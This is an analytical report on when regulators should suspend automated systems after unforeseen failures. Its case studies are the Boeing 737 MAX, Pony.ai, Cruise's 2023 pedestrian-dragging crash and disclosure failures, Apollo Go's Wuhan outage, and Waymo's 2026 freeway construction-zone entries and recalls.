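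The calculation must also include the side effects of restrictions. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* notes that losing freeways can change the route, length and cost of rides. Cars diverted from freeways drive more miles on streets with pedestrians, so part of the risk moves to those streets. Some passengers will choose a human driver instead.

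B is the most disputed number. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its vehicles have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles. If that is right, passengers who switch to human drivers face more risk, and a long suspension of the whole service could injure more people than it protects. But the claim comes from the company and covers all its driverless miles. Waymo began freeway rides in California only in November 2025 and paused them for part of 2026, so the average probably reveals little about freeways. Road workers in a closed lane also bear a risk from which they gain nothing, and fewer crashes elsewhere do not compensate them.

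A company can usually repair a specific defect or avoid the places where it matters, and then the benefit of the remaining service is no reason to tolerate the defect. If an authority had to choose between the service with its defect and no service, a good overall record would be a strong argument for letting the service continue. Article 3.8 does not tell the DMV to count lost benefits. The term "unreasonable risk" allows it to count them, but the definition of an imminent hazard refers only to injury.

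That definition does take into account the length of the investigation. If a defect causes one severe injury every 200 days on average, the chance of at least one during a 30-day investigation is 14 per cent. Over 180 days it is 59 per cent. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "substantial likelihood", but the same defect comes closer to meeting it when the cause takes longer to find. Unforeseen failures often take longer to explain, which strengthens the case for an interim restriction.

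### Triggers fixed in advance

An authority could do some of this weighing before anything goes wrong by writing into a permit that the service must stop or shrink after a set number of specified events. The laws above mostly leave the decision to officials. Even under California's recall ground, the DMV "may" suspend but is not required to.

An automatic trigger prevents bargaining after the event because it sets beforehand how many incidents count as a pattern. According to Potter, Waymo called its freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". Each one may well look isolated to the people who run the service, and officials who have publicly supported it may be glad to agree. The company can also plan for the trigger by monitoring the relevant events and preparing a reduced service.

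Automatic action is also faster, and California already accepts something similar on a small scale. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The officials don't first have to show that the cars would cause problems there. A short, local restriction causes so little disruption that arguing about each case would waste time.

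The main objection is that someone has to choose the triggering event in advance, and an unforeseen failure may not produce it. A collision trigger would not be met if cars drove into closed lanes without hitting anyone. Broad triggers avoid this problem but take effect late.

A poorly chosen measure can also do harm. If the California DMV had suspended permits above a fixed rate of disengagements, a measure it has since abandoned, companies would have had a reason to tell test drivers to intervene later. Any automatic trigger rewards a company for classifying events so that they don't count, and the company usually supplies the figures.

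An automatic rule would also stop a safe fleet after a chance false alarm, without anyone weighing what the public loses. An authority can reduce this harm by attaching a milder consequence to the threshold, such as a compulsory review or a restriction that lapses after three weeks unless officials confirm it.

Recurrence after a repair is a good candidate for such a rule. Suppose a fleet had one event per 100,000 miles, and the company claims that an update has removed 95 per cent of them. Over the next 500,000 miles, the fleet should then have 0.25 events on average, compared with five if the update did nothing. Suppose the rule restricts the service after two events in that distance. If the company's claim is true, there is a 2.6 per cent chance that the rule would wrongly restrict the service. The chance of restriction is 96 per cent if the update did nothing and 71 per cent if it only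 halved the rate. The company would have little reason to call the threshold arbitrary, because it is based on the company's own prediction.

The rule would have to count outcomes, whatever their cause. A rule limited to the fault that Waymo repaired in November 2025 would not have counted the school-bus incident of January 2026, because that incident began with a remote worker's wrong answer, even though the children at the bus faced the same danger.

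## How regulators have used suspension: Boeing, Pony.ai, Cruise and Apollo Go

Officials with a general power to stop a system still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to do so. The fullest public record of such a decision concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. The software at fault in that airliner did not use machine learning, but the regulator faced the same problem of judging an unexpected failure while the product stayed in service.

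### A forecast of fifteen crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. One of its sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was wrong by 21 degrees. A program called MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a dangerously high angle that did not exist. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

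The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond, according to FlightGlobal. Its staff then estimated the remaining risk if Boeing did not change MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority published in 2020, they found that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people, even with the directive in force. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

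The forecast is less damning than it sounds, because nobody planned to fly the unrepaired aircraft for 30 years. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying from December to July would accumulate roughly 270 aircraft-years, so at the same rate the chance of a crash before the repair was just under 3 per cent. At about 190 deaths per crash, that is an average of five deaths, compared with 2,900 over the 30 years. An official might still have found this risk too high.

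The estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired. Boeing had evidence against this from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. If the assumed failure rate had been one pilot in ten, the forecast would have been 150 crashes over the fleet's life, with about a 24 per cent chance of one before July.

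The second crash came 14 weeks after the estimate. By the FAA's figures, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1 per cent, so the second crash was strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

FAA officials later gave differing accounts of their decision. The agency said it had used the estimate to confirm that its directive was right, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Its head, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash at the time, but later wrote that it had known about the faulty sensor and the part MCAS played. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, said the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene. The FAA was therefore counting on human backup, as Uber did in Tempe, for a failure that most pilots had not heard of before November.

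The National Academies later reviewed the FAA's risk method and made 13 recommendations. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* says the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the reviewers.

### The grounding and the return to service

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The next day, the FAA told foreign authorities that it had no data to act on. By 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France and Germany had all grounded the aircraft, but that evening the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding".

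The FAA changed its position the following day. In a morning call, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two aircraft had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part of the wing flaps in a position that allows MCAS to operate. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m.

The FAA had waited for physical evidence that the crashes had a common cause. The foreign authorities grounded the aircraft knowing only that two nearly new airliners of the same type had crashed within five months. They turned out to be right, though a regulator who always acted on so little evidence would sometimes ground a safe aircraft.

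In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a software fix would take about six weeks. The grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too high. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. Boeing had sold the aircraft on the promise that they wouldn't need to, but it dropped that position in January 2020.

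These changes corrected assumptions that engineers had made years earlier. In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had not repeated their failure analysis after a redesign of MCAS. They had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. Yet Boeing concluded that it had broken no rule, and an unfinished FAA review reached the same conclusion in February 2019. A regulator that acted only on rule violations would have had no reason to ground the aircraft.

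The long grounding also led engineers working on MCAS, and others, to find further problems in the aircraft, including manufacturing defects, that seemed unrelated to the crashes.

### Pony.ai and the rounding error

The California DMV had taken action against only two driverless-car companies by June 2026, according to the California State Assembly paper. The first was Pony.ai. In October 2021, one of its test cars hit a centre divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut itself down.

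A rounding error had caused the shutdown. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so two calculations that should give the same answer can differ in the last digits. For example, a computer typically calculates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. One of Pony.ai's diagnostic checks could treat a harmless difference of this kind as a sign that the car's estimated location was wrong. The check was meant to protect the car from bad location data, but it switched off the driving system while the car was moving.

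Pony.ai corrected the code at once and recalled three vehicles. NHTSA considered the remedy sufficient and did not require the company to take the vehicles off the road permanently. The repair removed one cause of sudden software shutdowns. Unless the company also changes what happens after a shutdown, one with a different cause could still send a car into a divider within seconds. Requiring a safety driver covers more of these causes, though the driver has very little time to react.

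The DMV took away Pony.ai's permit soon after the crash. The California State Assembly's paper calls this a revocation, but it also uses that word for Cruise, whose permits the DMV only suspended. Its account of what came next is confusing, because it reports both that the DMV let Pony.ai drive again by late 2022 with a safety driver on board and that the company lost its permit a second time over its test drivers and regained it at the end of the year. Pony.ai later moved its operations out of California.

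Pony.ai thus satisfied the federal regulator, NHTSA, by correcting its code, but the state DMV required a person in the car. NHTSA had to judge whether the company had fixed a particular defect, while the DMV had to decide the broader question of whether the company could be trusted to drive with nobody on board.

### Cruise and the collision of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, allowed it to operate commercially at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. Cruise then agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet.

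On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise car waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash that followed from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes.

When the light turned green, a woman was about to enter the crosswalk on the far side against her signal. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car sped up from about 5 to 13 mph while she crossed its lane. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The software predicted that her path and the Nissan's could meet, but it did not check for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and she ended up in front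 of the Cruise car.

The car could still have missed her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane, but by then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something was in the road ahead, but too late to make much difference. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to pull over, with the woman underneath. She had been so close to the front of the car that its body partly hid her from the laser scanners, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after certain collisions and reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the chance of another crash. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

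The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software slowed the car to a stop because it could no longer control the car's movement accurately. The software still had not detected that someone was trapped, although one camera had her legs in view throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. Cruise employees had considered it unrealistic to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such an impact, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Cruise could have prevented the dragging without predicting the exact sequence, which may well have been an unknown unknown. A rule that the car must stay still after hitting something that might be a person would have been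 enough, and the software had already treated the object ahead as a possible person when it braked.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation, or having a safety driver on board, could have prevented the dragging entirely. Koopman suggests that Cruise didn't make the car wait because robotaxis that blocked traffic had attracted heavy criticism, which gave the company a motive to move stopped cars out of the way quickly. He offers no direct evidence for this, but if he is right, pressure to keep robotaxis from blocking traffic made this accident worse.

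### What the DMV saw

Cruise's staff met the DMV on the morning after the collision but did not mention the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it by then, and notes from a preparatory meeting described it as the biggest issue.

The two sides disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the Public Utilities Commission. The firm thought it more likely that Cruise employees had played, or tried to play, the full 45 seconds, but that a poor internet connection kept the officials from seeing it properly. A forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown.

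Some evidence supports the company's version. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours. The same afternoon, it showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it. But Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, and a senior lawyer and the communications director had approved a draft of the first one without it. During the night, a senior manager had also proposed first showing regulators a four-second clip establishing the Nissan driver's fault, though Cruise apparently never used it.

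Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no officials. Koopman recommends reading both commissioned reports as attempts to put Cruise in the best possible light. Still, the firm harshly criticized Cruise's decision to play a video and wait for questions, which it considered a fundamental misunderstanding of what a regulated business owes its regulator.

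For the DMV's purposes, the dispute over the video matters less than Cruise's failure to mention the car's second movement. An official who watches a frozen screen and isn't told about that movement will reach the wrong conclusion about the car, whatever the presenter intended.

### The order, the recall and the end of the service

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the immediate suspension of two Cruise permits, one for commercial service and one for driverless testing. The grounds were that the cars were unsafe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and that its conduct created an unreasonable risk. The DMV had received the complete video on 13 October and acted on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. The California State Assembly paper states that the DMV "revoked" Cruise's permit, but the announcement covers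 two permits and uses "suspension", and the order on driverless testing uses "suspended".

The California DMV based that order on one collision, which involved a car in commercial service, not a test car. But the DMV wrote that the car's behaviour raised the same concern about the test fleet, which "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner". Without claiming to know how often the cars would fail, it treated the uncertainty itself as an unreasonable risk until it could determine whether they were safe.

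The DMV also treated the omission itself as a danger, because the missing facts had hindered its assessment of the cars. Under the order, Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The order did not apply to Waymo, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Cruise could ask for a hearing within 60 days, but a request would not lift the suspension.

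Koopman argues that poor communication, more than the collision, was the main reason Cruise had to stop. The timing gives his view some support, since the DMV had the full video for 11 days before it found that immediate suspension was necessary. But an agency may need that long to analyse a video and question the company, and the first ground in the order concerns only how the car behaved. These facts don't show whether prompt disclosure would have let Cruise keep its permits.

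Cruise had chosen not to stop its fleet after the collision. Its chief executive called the event an extremely rare "edge case" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles, and this was the first time one had injured a pedestrian. That record is weaker than it sounds, because one event in five million miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as about one per million miles.

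Cruise paused driverless operations in every city a few days after the order. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 driving systems, with an update that would have kept the car still after the October collision. Cruise listed the car's decision to pull over as the defect, but not earlier problems such as ignoring a likely collision in the next lane or braking late, although Exponent had found that earlier braking could have avoided hitting the woman or reduced her injuries.

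Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that after the suspension Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff. To return, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension, but it never regained its driverless permits. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and the service did not return. The suspension had no end date, and in practice it had the same effect as a revocation.

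### Apollo Go in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the streets of Wuhan, China. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the stoppage to a fault in the company's cloud system, the remote computers the cars communicate with. One passenger reported that the car's emergency button repeatedly disconnected him and that he needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

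Nobody was hurt in the Wuhan incident, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). Local police blamed a system fault. As of July, neither Baidu nor the government had published a detailed explanation of the cause.

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended commercial rides throughout Wuhan. The evidence for a nationwide freeze is weaker. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said China had stopped issuing new permits, so no company could add cars, start a test project or enter another city. They also said that three national agencies had asked cities to review the safety of their services, and that the Wuhan suspension would last while local authorities investigated.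 The Standard reported that Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze.

The freeze appears to have ended. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that some cities gradually began issuing permits after an industry-wide review finished in late June. Firmer evidence came in July, when the Chinese company Momenta announced that it had received a permit for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go was reportedly carrying passengers again in three districts of Wuhan by 3 August. Residents had posted pictures of its cars on the road since early July, some with safety drivers.

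Existing services elsewhere kept running during the freeze. Pony.ai and another Chinese company, WeRide, both said that their cars were operating normally. The authorities limited the growth of the industry but did not reduce the risk from cars already on the road. Stopping WeRide from buying cars achieved nothing if only Baidu's cloud system could fail in this way, but if other companies' cars also depended on a remote system that could disable them all at once, the pause gave the authorities time to find out before the fleets grew.

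Chinese regulators had frozen approvals before, for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A permit freeze in China therefore does not by itself show that officials have found a technical danger.

### What prompted action and what allowed a return

| Case | What prompted the stop | Time from first serious event | Who had to stop | What a return required |
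|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | A second crash and evidence of a common cause | 135 days; 3 days after the second crash | All US operators of the type | New software, procedures and pilot training |
| Pony.ai | One collision | Soon after the crash | One company | Corrected code; a safety driver |
| Cruise | One severe injury and undisclosed facts | 22 days | One company's driverless cars in California | Proof that the deficiencies were corrected; never achieved |
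| Apollo Go | More than 100 cars stopping at once | 1 day | Apollo Go in Wuhan; reportedly new permits for every company | A safety review; details unpublished |

In these cases, regulators responded to visible events, not to a safety performance indicator crossing its threshold or a claim in a safety case turning out to be false. The closest to such a trigger was the FAA's forecast of December 2018, which gave a numerical warning before the second crash but did not lead to a grounding. Because an authority eventually acted in all of these cases, they can't show how often authorities leave a dangerous system running.

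The two regulators differed most in who had to produce evidence. The FAA wanted proof that the 737 MAX was unsafe, and grounded it only when Boeing supplied some. The California DMV stopped Cruise because it could not yet tell whether the cars were safe, and Cruise then had to convince it that they were. After an unforeseen failure that nobody can yet explain well, the FAA's approach keeps the system running, while the DMV's stops it. The DMV's approach was easier to adopt because Cruise had only a few hundred cars in one state, and San Francisco had other taxis. Grounding an airliner flown by 59 airlines disrupted far more travel, although a failure could also do much more harm.

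Intermediate measures might have served both American agencies better than doing nothing or stopping everything. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft in the months between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. A freeze on deliveries after the first crash, like the one reported in China, would have let airlines keep the aircraft they had and reduced the fleet's total flying over that period by roughly a quarter, but it would not have made any single flight safer. California's DMV could not order partial restrictions until 2026.

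Suspending one company makes sense if the fault is specific to its design, as Pony.ai's rounding error was, but is harder to justify if the fault lies in an assumption that competitors share. The Cruise order did not require Waymo to show what its cars would do after running someone over. A regulator could have asked every permit holder that question without suspending any of them, and the answers would have been useful even if only Cruise had the defect.

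Some conditions for a return were also easier for outsiders to check than others. The FAA required specific changes to the 737 MAX, and any airline or pilot could confirm that they had been made. Cruise had to take "appropriate action", with no stated test for its cars to pass. In Wuhan, the taxis are back, but passengers cannot judge the repair because no cause has been published. If the cars stop again, nobody outside the company and the authorities will be able to tell whether the cause is the old fault or a new one.

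## Waymo and freeway construction zones in 2026: a repair followed by recurrence

In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The company took its cars off freeways, updated their software and brought them back, but within months they were entering closed lanes again. Its federal filings list the changes it made in between, so outsiders can examine the repair as well as the failures.

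### Thirteen entries in April and May

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It described the first failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them.

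On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking the closure and into lanes with active construction. The April restriction had either ended by then or never applied there. The next day, the committee imposed a new one, this time to last until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. SFist (2026) reported that the new restriction took Waymo's cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

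Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and the company reported it on 12 June, within the federal deadline of five working days. The seven weeks of meetings before the decision did not count towards the deadline. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, which Waymo said differed from its other systems because they could drive on freeways without a human driver.

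### The June and July versions of the recall report

Waymo filed one version of the report on 17 June and another on 2 July. Both give the same defect and chronology. In the June version, Waymo described the remedy in one sentence, promising software to avoid construction zones and to detect when a car is inside one, along with "additional operational protocols". NHTSA's acknowledgement letter of the same day, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described the remedy as still under development.

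In the version that NHTSA received in July, Waymo listed the changes and dated the first installations to 16 June, a day before it filed a report with almost no detail about the new software. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank both times. It came closest to giving a cause in the description of the defect, where it wrote that a car might enter a construction zone because it wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, because it did not recognise the zone, or for both reasons. Waymo does not say how many of the 18 May entries each explanation applies to. For the Phoenix events, it mentions only a failure to recognise the closure signs.

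### Which specification levels the repair touched

The two explanations appear to concern different levels of the specification. A car that doesn't recognise a coned-off lane has a weakness in its trained model (level 6), perhaps because nobody asked for enough training images of such lanes (level 5). A car that recognises the closure but enters it to avoid something else is following a poor rule for choosing between hazards (level 4). But if Waymo's software learned that rule from examples, this fault may also lie at level 5 or 6.

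The table matches the July remedy to the levels by inference, because Waymo has published neither a root cause nor its internal requirements.

| Change listed in July | Level it appears to touch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | 6, perhaps 5 | The model missed zones it should have found |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | 4 | The whole car must choose differently |
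| Lower speed when the car may be in a zone | 4 | The car must act before it is certain |
| Better response to emergency vehicles in a zone | 4, perhaps 3 | The scenario list may have lacked this combination |
| Better identification of planned closures | 3 | Waymo can keep cars away from known zones |
| More remote assistance after an entry | 4 | A person gets a larger part in the response |

Recognition and priority can also combine to cause a single error. Suppose software gives a danger score to each possible move. Staying behind a braking lorry scores 5. Moving into the next lane would score 10 if that lane were closed, but the software estimates only a 30 per cent chance of a closure, so the move scores 3 and the car changes lanes. Engineers could prevent this by improving recognition until the software estimates a 60 per cent chance, or by doubling the score for a closed lane. Either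 change raises the move's score to 6. Someone who saw only the lane change could not tell whether recognition or priority was at fault.

Raising the score or lowering the speed does little when the software is confidently wrong. If it puts the chance of a closure at 1 per cent, even doubling the score gives the move a danger of only 0.2. The car also would not slow down, because the software has not identified a possible construction zone.

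Remote assistance has a different limit, which is communication delay. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed out that delays matter more at 70 mph, when a car has fractions of a second to respond. A car at that speed travels 31 metres a second, so if a remote worker needed ten seconds to understand the scene and reply, the car would be more than 300 metres into the zone unless it had already slowed down.

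### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Waymo resumed passenger rides on freeways on 29 July, first in Phoenix (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). This was a month after the resumption date in the recall report, perhaps because Waymo first used the freeways without paying passengers. It added freeway service in Austin in September.

On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes how the car briefly used the shoulder before the officers blocked it.

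The summer repair may not have covered the I-280 incident. Waymo had improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it might be in a construction zone. If there was no construction zone on that stretch of I-280, the improvement would not have applied.

Also on 6 November, Waymo restricted the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. On 9 November, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report, reports 11 such entries since 1 October. None caused a reported collision or injury.

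Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, numbered 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The wider scope suggests that the problem is not limited to the older generation. Waymo attributed the vehicles' entries into closed lanes to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of the month it still had no permanent remedy and had stopped all freeway trips as an interim measure. Also on 19 November, Waymo recalled the fleet for failing to respond properly to people directing traffic by hand at intersections. It had finished the update for that fault on 6 November.

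Without the freeway mileage, these counts don't show how much the June repair helped. The recall report lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and there were 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars drove equally far on freeways each day in both periods, the rate per mile fell by about a fifth. If they drove three times as far each day in the autumn, it fell by more than 70 per cent. The autumn count also starts two months after passengers returned to freeways, so it omits August and September.

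Even on the more favourable estimate, there would still have been an entry every three or four days. It is also unclear whether the repair was incomplete, a later software release weakened it, or the cars met kinds of closure that it did not cover. Lane closures are among the most familiar hazards on a freeway, and after April Waymo knew that its cars could miss them. The autumn entries were therefore a known kind of failure, although the reason they happened despite the repair may have been an unknown unknown.

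### An imminent hazard without an injury

On 11 November, the California DMV used its new power to restrict part of a service, and it announced the decision six days later. The order applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway service had been available in five of the company's 13 operating areas.

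The DMV based its finding of an imminent hazard on "recurring incursions" into zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. It noted that the November incidents occurred after an earlier restriction and corrective action.

The lack of collisions, which Waymo stressed in its reply, is weak evidence of safety. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 11 entries without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate of nearly one in four entries. The 11 entries probably provide less evidence than 11 independent trials would, since cars that enter the same closure on the same night face similar conditions.

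The legal test is whether a severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation can finish, so the frequency of entries also matters. At the autumn rate, about 16 more entries would occur during a 60-day investigation. If, to take an invented figure, one entry in 50 severely injured someone, the chance of at least one severe injury in that time would be 28 per cent. The calculation shows how a hazard can be imminent even though no single entry is likely to hurt anyone.

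Recurrence also strengthened the DMV's case by giving officials less reason to trust any new promise that a change would be enough. In May, they could expect an update to solve the problem. By November, Waymo had repaired its software and then narrowed its operations, and cars had entered closed lanes after each change.

The DMV had evidence against freeway driving specifically, so it limited its order to freeways. Higher speed leaves less time to correct a mistake and makes a collision worse. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. But if the cars fail to recognise some closures, they may fail on city streets too, where the same mistake would do less damage. The order would then reduce the harm from the fault, but the fault could still occur on roads the order doesn't cover.

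### What Waymo must show to return

The freeway ban has no end date. Engadget reports that it will remain until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions to address the deficiencies that precipitated the restrictions". CBS News reports that the company must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

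This condition is broader than the June repair, which concerned construction zones and emergency vehicles near them. It is also vague, because the DMV has not published how many closures the cars must pass, what error rate it permits or which other situations the condition covers.

A numerical standard would be easiest to check if it counted encounters with closures instead of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. If its cars met a closure every 500 freeway miles, that would take 1.5 million miles. Sending the cars past known roadworks would be quicker, but the result would apply mainly to planned closures with ordinary signs and cones.

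Waymo has said it will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. Each time a specialist takes over near a closure, engineers would have to determine what the car would have done without the takeover. If they ignored these cases, they could mistake the specialists' skill for an improvement in the software.

### The overall record and one hazard

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. It claims 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It also reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) presents these figures alongside the doubts of Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab.

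If accurate, the figures are good evidence that the service as a whole injures fewer people than human driving would, but they have little bearing on closed freeway lanes. The data end in June, so they contain almost nothing about how the repaired software drives on freeways. Even a crash count that covered the autumn would have missed that season's entries, because they caused no reported collision.

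If crashes from this defect began to happen, they could also go unnoticed in a large total. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent would leave 180. Ten extra crashes in construction zones would raise that to 190, and the reduction would still be 81 per cent. For this hazard, it would be more useful to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes per million freeway miles.

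Reimer objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so a total mixes the records of many versions. Koopman's objection to the RAND mileage figure is similar. Reimer accepts human driving as a reasonable starting point for measuring safety, but thinks a growing service must become "magnitudes safer".

Suppose the 270 million miles were divided equally among 30 software versions, or 9 million each. At the national rate implied by the RAND figures, human drivers would injure about seven people in 9 million miles. A version that is 82 per cent better would injure about one. That distance would usually be enough to distinguish such a version from one that is as good as a human driver. It would not reliably reveal an update that doubled the risk, because two or three injuries instead of one could easily be chance. Waymo's long record therefore gives some reason to trust a new version,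 but that version could be considerably worse than earlier ones before the difference was clear from its own crash count.

### The safety cost of keeping cars off freeways

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. If 5 per cent of them used freeways, for ten miles each, its cars would drive about 2.1 million freeway miles in 60 days. Human drivers would injure roughly 1.6 people over that distance at the national rate. If Waymo's cars injure 82 per cent fewer people, and every passenger switched to a human driver on the same route, the pause would lead to about 1.3 additional injuries.

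But the pause also prevents about 16 entries into closed lanes, so it prevents more injuries than it causes if more than about one in 12 of those entries would injure someone. Eleven entries without an injury are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below one in 12.

Several of these assumptions could be wrong. The share of rides on freeways is invented, and human drivers probably injure fewer people per mile on freeways than on other roads, which would make the pause less harmful. The calculation leaves out passengers who stay with Waymo and take longer routes on city streets. It also counts every injury equally, although a worker hit by a car at freeway speed is likely to suffer far more than a passenger in a typical minor crash.

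## How far back to reopen the specification after a failure

After a failure, engineers have to decide how much of their earlier work to redo. The simplest repair is to add the failed case to the training data and retrain the model. But if the failure came from a false assumption made while listing hazards or scenarios, retraining leaves that assumption in place, and it can cause a different failure later. The most thorough repair is to start again from the system's purpose, but this discards sound evidence and may keep a useful service off the road for a year or more. Most failures need something in between. Waymo's repair of June 2026 seems to have changed several levels of the specification, yet its cars drove into closed freeway lanes again that autumn. The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to whether engineers have gone back far enough.

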